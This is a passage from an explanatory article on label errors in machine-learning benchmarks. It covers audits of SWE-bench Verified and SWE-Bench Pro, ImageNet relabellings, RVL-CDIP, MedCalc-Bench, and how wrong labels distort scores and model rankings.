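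If the auditor knows that the annotators are right 90% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the 25.2% to 19%, with a margin of about 3.1 points. Correcting the three-person result the same way gives a margin of about 4.2 points. Single labels are then more precise again, but only because the auditor has a reliable figure for the annotators' accuracy. An auditor can get that figure by mixing in items whose right answer is certain, as Guo did, and including enough of them that the correction doesn't depend on just 14 images.

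## What did successive checks of the SWE-bench coding benchmarks find?

Since 2024, at least six teams have checked SWE-bench or its two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The error rates they published vary from 5% to 68%, largely because the teams checked different tasks, divided by different totals and disagreed about what counts as a fault.

### How a programmer's tests became the answer key

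*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from 93,139 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A program kept the 11,407 that the projects had accepted, that changed a test file, and whose text contained a phrase such as "fixes #24", where 24 is the number of a reported issue. It then ran each project's tests on the code before and after the change, and kept the 2,294 cases that installed properly and had at least one test that went from failing to passing.

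Each task gives an AI model the text of the issue and the project's code from before the change. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests. The fix counts as correct only if it passes the tests that the original change turned from failing to passing, along with older tests that should still pass. The tests are therefore the label, and the phrase "fixes #24" links the change to the issue.

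Test results show whether a fix resolves an issue only if the tests check exactly what the issue asks for. But the programmer wrote them to check one particular fix, not knowing that anyone would use them to judge other fixes.

The task pylint-4551 is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The programmer who solved it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem another way fails because the test file can't load. Jimenez and colleagues had foreseen this fault and meant to drop any task whose tests caused an import error on the unfixed code. The unfixed code has no `get_annotation`, so the filter should have removed this task.

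The task sympy-18199 has the opposite mismatch, with tests that cover more than the description. It comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three issues with the same function and listed all three in its message. The task description contains only the last one, although Jimenez and colleagues' method was to join the text of all linked issues. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. A later collection pipeline, *SWE-rebench* (2025), avoids the problem by skipping any change linked to more than one issue.

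### 2024: three developers per task

OpenAI had noticed such faults while using SWE-bench to track its own models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience checked 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, about three quarters of the benchmark. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then graded each task from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the issue was too vague, and whether the tests might reject valid fixes. A grade of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed.

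OpenAI used the strictest of each task's three grades, so one developer's objection was enough to remove a task. Developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160. It chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many as it could of those that take longest to solve.

Because one developer's objection was enough to remove a task, the 68.3% removed can include good tasks and doesn't estimate how many were broken. If each developer wrongly objected to one good task in five, three developers working independently would all approve only 0.8³, or 51%, of the good tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict, but it wanted confidence in the remaining tasks and could spare some good ones.

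The developers' individual labels are public, so other researchers can apply a different rule. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) found only 112 removed tasks where all three developers thought the tests might reject valid fixes and none found the issue unclear or reported another major problem. This condition is narrow, since at least 31% of the 1,699 tasks had flags for both the issue and the tests, but the result suggests that many of the removals rested on one or two people's opinion.

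### 2025 and early 2026: the tasks that models kept failing

The next two audits both started with tasks that good models could not solve, where faulty tests are most likely to show up. Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that SWE-bench Verified has an error rate of 5% to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, published in June 2025 by the research group Epoch AI. The five best submissions on the public leaderboard had all failed the same 85 of the 500 tasks. Brand and Denain read 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. Also applying that rate to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved brings the total to 10%.

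They meant to be strict. They rejected one task in which the issue reported a failure with negative hours and the tests also covered negative minutes, though many reviewers would expect a competent programmer to handle both.

OpenAI's second audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers judged each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, as in pylint-4551. In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out, as in sympy-18199. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

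The 59% figure covers only the reviewed tasks. The 82 broken tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably.

The minimum is still well above Epoch AI's range. The choice of tasks explains little of the gap, because if 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks had been invalid, the total would have been 48, just under 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers found fault with a larger share of the tasks they read, perhaps because six people are more likely to notice a problem. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed", though its page still gives the earlier 5–10% estimate.

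### Why the first screening left flaws behind

Any one of three developers could veto a task, but each may still have missed many of the flawed ones. If all 1,160 removed tasks were truly flawed, 82 more flawed tasks got through, and the developers made their mistakes independently, each must have missed about 40% of the flawed tasks. Some of the removed tasks were almost certainly fine, which would make that share higher.

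It seems more likely that the developers missed the same flaws. They were not necessarily experts in the projects they were judging, and OpenAI deliberately tolerated small faults by keeping tasks with a grade of 1. A narrow test is also hard to recognise by reading, because it agrees with the original fix. The problem appears only when someone writes a different fix that works and the tests reject it. Few models could write such a fix in 2024, since GPT-4o solved only a third of the Verified tasks.

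SWE-Bench Pro's makers had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests, and had a separate model judge read the failed attempts of strong coding systems. The judge flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the agent had missed.

### Training data as a separate fault

Like other crawled benchmarks, SWE-bench comes from public material that AI companies also train on, so a model may already have seen the solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the new code and the line numbers of the change for one Django task when given only the task's identifier.

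Memorised solutions can also hide unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model passed, and its reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that has memorised the project's history can therefore pass an unfair test that lowers the score of a model working from the description. An audit of failed tasks will overlook any unfair tests that the model passed from memory.

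OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of memorised solutions.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

The company Scale AI had designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid these faults. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, took versions of a project's code from just before and just after a change, and again used the tests that came with the change. To limit memorisation, they chose public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them, and bought private code from startups. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects.

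People then rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements based on the tests, along with the names of any new functions that the tests call. These additions would have fixed pylint-4551. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with them and 8.4% without. Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported its own audit of the 731 tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks (39%). Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

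- AI agents examined each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five experienced engineers judged each task, and further reviewers looked at cases where they disagreed. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the book catalogue Open Library. The description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

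Both percentages would be minimums, because they count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. But they could also be too high, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks and could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion.

Much of the gap between the two reviews comes from tests that are too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose low test coverage as the fault, meaning that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' total is 24.7% and the agents' is 23.3%, so they nearly agreed on how many tasks had unfair tests or bad instructions, although they did not always put the same task in the same category.

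This also helps reconcile OpenAI's figures with outside ones. A developer who independently audited the whole public set, not just flagged tasks, reported that 15% to 24% were unsolvable because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. That count excludes lenient tests. The training study *One to More, More to One* (2026) used a public audit to drop 112 of the 731 tasks (15%), with the aim of removing only those with published evidence against them. Both figures may come from the same audit, so they shouldn't be treated as independent evidence.

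### The makers' repair

Scale AI answered in October 2026 with a new version, which it produced with the company Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. Altogether they changed or removed 480 tasks, or 66%. They count each task once, under the fault that its main change addressed:

| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped |
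|---|---|---|
| The grading program or its environment can decide the result, whatever the solution | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
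| All | 391 | 89 |

The 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. About half of the 480 tasks are in the first row, and most of the repairs there changed only the grading files, for example by running just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite. The old setup sometimes ran out of memory or time, but it didn't necessarily grade all of these tasks wrongly. The second, third and fifth rows contain the faults closest to OpenAI's categories. They cover 190 tasks, or 26%, which is close to OpenAI's lower figure.

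OpenAI's filter had flagged only 286 tasks, so at least 194 of the 480 changed tasks must have been among those that OpenAI didn't review.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that Scale's last two automated audits had flagged. Some flags were wrong, and those claiming that the instructions gave away the solution were wrong most often. The team never changed a test to match an instruction, and it usually removed tasks with faulty tests. If the instructions were at fault, one engineer edited them, and a second, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a fix from the edited version. The team kept the edit only if that fix passed the hidden tests.

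One repaired task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The original instructions were to use the folder's name if the application's own name was unreadable. Two AI systems did so and returned "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The new instructions are to remove the ".app" ending.

A blind re-implementation is much better evidence than a second opinion because it can fail. Success shows that a careful engineer can pass the tests from the instructions alone, but not that every correct fix would pass. Dan and colleagues also found that each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one leading AI system, which doesn't show this either.

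A separate team released its own repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in September. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow.

### Checking every task with model judges

The human audits of SWE-bench Verified did not examine most of its tasks. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate all 500 Verified tasks and all 731 original Pro tasks. Each model saw only the task description and the tests, and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models judged that some of these fixes would fail. This criterion flagged 117 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 Pro tasks (35%).

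Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks whose status earlier audits had settled. Together, the judges caught 65 of 67 tasks with unfair tests from the 2024 rejects and 35 of 45 from the tasks that SWE-Bench Pro Verified had repaired. They wrongly flagged 4 of 94 Verified tasks that annotators had cleared and nearly all leading systems had solved. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers the 23% for Verified to about 22%. The correction would raise the 35% for Pro to about 42% if the false-alarm rate is the same there, which nobody has measured. The test cases were clear, so the judges are probably less accurate on borderline tasks.

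At a rate of 22%, about 110 Verified tasks would have unfair tests, whereas OpenAI's engineers found 75 among the 138 they read. Part of the difference may come from the judges applying a stricter standard. They called the fault mild in 78 of the 117 flagged tasks, such as when a test requires one particular wording of an error message. An engineer might accept such a test if most programmers would choose the same words.

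The flags were concentrated where the earlier auditors had looked. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. That 5% is hardly more than the judges' false-alarm rate, so perhaps few of the easily solved tasks have unfair tests.

Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unfair requirements in the flagged tests, checked that the original fix still passed and the unfixed code still failed, and then reran 2,186 fixes that had failed only the disputed tests. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more fixes pass, so for comparison they forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed fixes then passed. The gap supports the flags, but some of the 61% must be wrong fixes that passed only because the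 tests were weaker. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the judges, so the two steps are not fully independent.

Another tool, PAIChecker, directly checked whether code changes matched their linked issues. Aggarwal and Hu report that it found mismatches in 13.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

### Fixes that pass but shouldn't

Tests can also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu report that a team's additional tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked projects' maintainers to review fixes that had passed the tests and found that many were not good enough to merge. Maintainers may reject a working fix for its style, so their rejection rate does not measure how often the tests graded fixes wrongly.

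METR counted every fix that failed the tests as a rejection without asking maintainers about it, reasoning that the 2024 screening had probably removed most of the unfair tests. That assumption is harder to defend after OpenAI's February audit and Aggarwal and Hu's reruns, which suggest that a sizeable share of the failed fixes were good.

Epoch AI's and OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench Verified started from failed tasks. Audits that start this way will find few weak tests, because a wrong fix that passes weak tests is counted as a success.

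## How much do wrong labels change scores and rankings?

If a share *e* of a benchmark's labels is wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 1 − *e*, because it loses a point on each mislabeled item. With 10% wrong labels, it scores 90%. A model can score higher only by giving some wrong answers that match wrong labels.

An ordinary model's score depends on two rates. One is *a*, the share of correctly labelled items it gets right. The other is *m*, the share of wrongly labelled items on which it gives the same wrong answer as the label:

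measured score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and model A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled items and model B on 92%. If each matches 5% of the wrong labels by luck, A scores 86.0% and B 83.3%. Both scores are about nine points too low, but A still leads by 2.7 points instead of 3. On yes-or-no items the gap shrinks to 2.4 points, because a wrong answer to a mislabelled item always matches the label, and the weaker model gives more wrong answers. Random errors would have to affect half the labels to erase the gap there.

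Now suppose that B trained on data with the same kinds of wrong label and has learned to reproduce 40% of them. It scores 86.8% and overtakes A, although it is worse at the task. In general, B overtakes A when its lead in matching wrong labels is more than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e* times as large as A's lead on the correctly labelled items. The necessary lead falls quickly as the error rate rises:

| Share of wrong labels | Score of a perfect model | Lead in matching wrong labels that cancels a one-point lead on the other items |
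|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99 points |
| 3% | 97% | 32 points |
| 10% | 90% | 9 points |
| 30% | 70% | 2.3 points |
| 60% | 40% | 0.7 points |

### Ten test sets with stable rankings

The best-known measurement of these effects comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item that was checked, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them accepted it. This confirmed 51% of the flags checked. The error rate was at least 3.3% on average, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches). Datasets that relied more on automatic collection generally had more errors.

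For ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 label errors among 50,000 images, or 5.8%. Northcutt and his co-authors then compared 34 models on the original and corrected test sets, and the rankings were essentially the same.

Correcting the labels greatly changed the ranking of the 34 models on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, came first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues think that larger models are better at learning the regular patterns in the wrong labels. The ranking on the full test changed little because these images were only 2.9% of it. At that share, a model's lead in matching wrong labels has to be about 33 times its deficit on the other images to make up for it. When the researchers removed correctly labelled images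 at random, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels once the mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test.

Part of that reversal probably comes from how the images were chosen. A program flagged them using a ResNet-50's predictions, and the corrected label that workers agreed on was the one this model had suggested. This gave models similar to ResNet-50 an advantage on this subset, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. A fairer comparison would use wrong labels that people found without a model's help.

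The 5.8% figure is also a minimum. Experts who checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet images found a problem with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. But in more than half of these cases, the picture contained the labelled object along with an object from another category. If we count only pictures without the labelled object, the experts' figures imply a total of about 9%.

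Two complete relabellings of the same images give similar or higher rates of wrong labels. According to Guo, ReImageNet has a box around every noticeable object and counts a label as wrong if no box has its category, which gives the 11.1% mentioned earlier. For ReaL (2020), raters accepted or rejected categories proposed by a set of models, and 15.7% of the original labels fail that test. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for 86% of the images. In 30% of the images, the label is correct but several objects are labelled, so a model can name an object that is present and still be marked wrong.

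### Models that reproduce wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors*, copying mattered only on a small subset of the data, but it matters much more on RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its 400,000 pages come from an archive that lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to make public, and the dataset's makers warned in 2015 that some of the archive's tags were missing or wrong.

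Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven undergraduate volunteers check every page, which took about two years. The project lead reviewed every page that a volunteer had rejected or was unsure about. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong:

- 5.2% were on pages that fit none of the 16 categories.
- 3.8% were on pages that belonged in a different category.
- 1.5% were on pages that fit more than one category.

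The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31% for letters. Most of the letters that they moved to another category were really memos.

A perfect classifier would therefore score at most about 91%, even if it matched the label on every page that fits several categories. The best published model scores 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, that model must have matched at least 87% of the plainly wrong labels.

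Models can do this because the errors follow patterns that also occur in the training data. For example, the collection contains hundreds of copies of a notice that an image is not available online, and most are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 such notices in the test set as advertisements, including 11 with other labels.

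Other faults in the dataset probably help models copy labels. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, so a test page with a wrong label may match a training page with the same wrong label. Lawyers' identification codes are still on 92% of the pages, and a classifier given only features of these codes picks the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. A leading model's score fell 11 points when Larson and Leach removed the codes.

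The original release didn't define its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote definitions during the review, based on what each category contained. On a sample of 1,500 pages the annotators' Fleiss's kappa was 0.74, which leaves some labels open to dispute. A model that matches nearly 90% of the "wrong" labels may also have learned a filing rule that the new definitions don't capture. Even then, a high score measures how well the model reproduces the archive's filing rather than how well it recognises a letter.

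The differences between the top models on this benchmark are small. LayoutLMv3, a model that reads a page's text, image and layout together, beat its predecessor by 0.19 points in the base versions. Because 10.5% of the labels are wrong, a model can gain that much just by matching 1.8 percentage points more of the wrong labels. The previous generation's 0.82-point gain would require matching 7.8 percentage points more of them. The scores alone don't show how much of either gain came from matching wrong labels. The software that turns the scanned image into text has a larger effect, changing accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points for the same model design.

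Larson and Leach also fixed all the defects together and retrained 13 models on the corrected data. The models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before, and LayoutLMv3 was the most accurate at 96.5%. These gains combine several repairs that may have opposite effects, since correcting labels should raise scores while removing duplicates should lower them.

The most misleading comparison on RVL-CDIP is probably between models trained on the dataset and models given only the category names. A model given only the names has had less opportunity to learn the dataset's labeling mistakes, so even if it classified every page correctly, it would rank below dozens of trained models with published scores above 91%.

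### Wrong labels that hide good answers

When models haven't learned the wrong labels, scores fall instead, as on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical arithmetic. Each item gives a patient's notes and asks for one of 55 scores or measurements that doctors use, such as an estimate of bleeding risk. The benchmark's builders used GPT-3.5 to match notes to questions, GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from the notes, and their own scripts to calculate the answers.

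These steps failed in different ways. GPT-4 seems to have copied a patient's haemoglobin value as albumin, a different blood protein. One script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, twice. One question asks for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. A faulty script is especially damaging because it can affect every question that uses that calculator. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) checks the code of all 55 calculators against the original publications or clinical guidelines to find such errors.

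In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues used five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out the answers to all 1,047 test questions from the notes, without access to the official labels. The copies could search the web, run code and decline to answer. They reached sufficient agreement on 887 questions. For 220 of these, the new answer differed from the official one by more than 5%, and for another 66 the copies agreed that the notes did not support any answer. These 286 questions are 27.3% of the test. A separate audit, in which the same model was given details of how each label had been made, flagged 26.6%.

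Three physicians then answered 50 of the questions on which the old and new labels differed most. They agreed with the new label on 37 and the old one on 10, so they rejected the old label 80% of the time and the new one about a quarter of the time. Ye and colleagues call 27% a minimum because the 160 unresolved questions may contain more errors. The true rate could be lower, though, because some of the 286 replaced labels may have been right. If the physicians' 80% rejection rate holds for all 286, about 22% of the test's labels are wrong, not counting any among the 160.

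Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions with the old labels, and 16 to 23 points higher with the new ones. Only 601 of the 887 labels (68%) stayed the same after relabelling, so a model that gave every new answer would have scored about 68% on the old test. The four models' old scores were close together because they were all near that score, which left little room for the better models to stand out. The gain from relabelling also differed between models by up to seven points, about as much as the gap between the first and last models on the old labels, so it could change their order.

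The gain of 16 to 23 points may be slightly too large because the new labels come mostly from one model. If another model misreads a medical rule in the same way, its wrong answer is scored as correct. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their five copies share this weakness.

They also tested whether a model would learn the wrong answers. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Both started at 28% on the physicians' 50 questions. By the end of training, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 questions and only about one point on related medical tests. The 50 questions exaggerate the effect because they are the ones where the old and new labels differed most.

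### How failure screens collect wrong labels

Models can fail an item because it is hard or because its label is wrong, and a failure screen keeps both kinds. Guo uses a simple formula to describe the result:

error rate among survivors = overall error rate × share of wrong labels that survive ÷ share of all items that survive

Guo tested this on ImageNet with 66 classifiers. All 66 misclassified the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images, or 3.8%. According to ReImageNet, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Keeping only these images therefore keeps about 21% of the wrongly labelled images (0.61 × 0.038 ÷ 0.111) and 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones (0.39 × 0.038 ÷ 0.889), so a wrongly labelled image is about 12 times as likely to be kept.

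If these 1,892 images were released as a hard benchmark, a perfect model would score about 39%. Only 11% of them are hard in the way a benchmark builder would want, meaning that the label is correct, the image shows a single labelled object, and every classifier gets it wrong. For 71%, at least one classifier named something that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture.

Less strict screens keep a smaller share of images with wrong labels. A screen that keeps only the images whose labels one ResNet-50 fails to predict selects a quarter of ImageNet, and 28% of those images have wrong labels. Each time Guo made the screen strict enough to halve the number of images kept, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

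Even when a dataset is clean, screening it for hard images can leave a subset with many wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 tiny pictures, only 0.8% of the labels disagree with most human viewers. Guo's strictest screens kept between 13 and 36 of these images, and about half of those had wrong labels. The best classifier on CIFAR-10 misses so few correctly labelled images that wrong labels make up much of what is left. We should expect the same in other benchmarks as models improve, because a screen that relies on a stronger model keeps fewer images that are hard but correctly labelled.

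Screening for questions that models fail also selects ambiguous ones. VQA v2 is a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. By this definition, 19% of official answers were disputed, compared with 66% for the questions that six models all failed.

Some released benchmarks avoid the effect. The audits of ImageNet-A found no more errors than in ImageNet, perhaps because people picked out the clear images after the screen had run. AdVQA, built from questions that had fooled models, has fewer disputed answers (10.5%) than VQA v2. Guo thinks this may be because its builders also threw out questions that annotators judged invalid.

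A benchmark built from images that models get wrong can still be difficult after its labels are checked. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified and kept the 444 that show only the labelled object according to both relabellings. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on the full 5,735 and 44% on the 444. But a builder who discards more than nine tenths of the candidates needs a very large collection to start with.

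### What correcting ImageNet-Hard changed

ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images that the model CLIP could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. Guo checked the half that come from ImageNet against ReImageNet, and 32% of those with a clear verdict had no correct label. That many errors might change the scores a lot.

The size of the change depends on how the grader treats the original labels. Guo first kept them and added ReImageNet's categories to the accepted answers. The best score among 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. But wrong original labels still count as correct under this rule, so a model can get credit for naming an object that isn't in the picture.

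Guo then counted a prediction as correct only if people had found that category in the image, and left out images that contain none of ImageNet's categories. The same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain of 1.0 point (interval −0.2 to 2.2). The total changed little because about 26% of the model's former errors turned out to be right, which added about nine points, while 13% of its former successes turned out to be wrong, which removed about eight.

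The ranking also changed little under the stricter rule. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, so about 3.5% of model pairs swapped order.

Correcting the labels made more difference to a comparison of robustness between types of model. A model is *robust* if it does better on a difficult test than its ordinary ImageNet score would predict. On ImageNet-Hard's original labels, 22 models that had trained on captioned pictures, and not on ImageNet's labels, scored 3.7 points lower than predicted. With corrected answers for the whole benchmark, they scored 2.1 points higher than predicted. Models that never trained on ImageNet's labels could be expected to gain from correcting them, but Guo's corrections outside the ImageNet half came from AI judges, and another model trained on captioned pictures had helped to propose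 the answers. On the half that people had relabelled, the shortfall only narrowed, from 12.5 points to 8.4.

### Why researchers disagree about rankings

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove progress despite having little scientific basis. He attributes this progress, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, to rankings carrying over from one dataset to another even though scores don't.

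Hardt's group made the ImageNot dataset as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping the same size and number of categories. A program chose the pictures from a web crawl by comparing their captions with the category, and nobody cleaned up the result. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the well-known image-recognition designs, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's relative improvement over earlier ones was also the same.

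That finding led to Dorner and Hardt's single-label theorem, which can fail when wrong labels systematically favour the worse classifier. Most of the disagreement about rankings is about how often this happens.

ImageNot can't answer that question. If larger networks are better at learning wrong labels, they would have the same advantage on both datasets, and the two rankings would still agree. The designs compared also span most of a decade of progress, so the gaps between many of them are wide. Northcutt and colleagues' 34 models likewise ranged in accuracy from roughly 60% to over 80% on ImageNet. Neither result is much help in ranking two models 0.2 points apart.

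Larson and Leach conclude that the small gaps between the leading models on RVL-CDIP do not seem to be differences in accuracy "in any straightforward sense". The arithmetic supports them, because matching a few percentage points more of the wrong labels is enough to explain those gaps. It also supports Hardt on the large gaps, because a model that is ten points better on the correctly labelled pages would fall behind only if its rival matched 85 percentage points more of the wrong labels.

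Corrected labels can also change the size of a difference without changing its direction. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models judge whether short programs were correct. An earlier study had found that models reject more correct programs when also asked to explain and repair any fault. Farrag found that the published test code for one set of programs never ran its checks. After a first audit of the labels, asking for an explanation and a repair raised the rate of wrong rejections by 5.4 points. After a second, closer audit, the increase was 2.2 points, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

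Label errors have an especially large effect in this study because the models actually reject few correct programs. With the original labels, the models seemed to reject 20.3% of the correct programs under the longer instruction, more than three times the final figure. The 533 pairs of programs from one of the three sources also covered only 91 distinct tasks, so a single wrong label could count several times.

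Farrag also cites a 2026 study that found that annotation errors distort both scores and rankings on benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. The rescoring of vulnerability detectors described earlier also affected models unevenly. One model lost 0.27 in F1 on BigVul, and another lost only 0.04.

Hardt does not extend his claim to today's language-model benchmarks. These often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest. The models' training data may also have included different amounts of test-like material, so Hardt suggests training every model briefly on the same task data before comparing them. But if the labels in that data contain the same errors as the test, this would also teach the models the errors, and some would learn them better than others.
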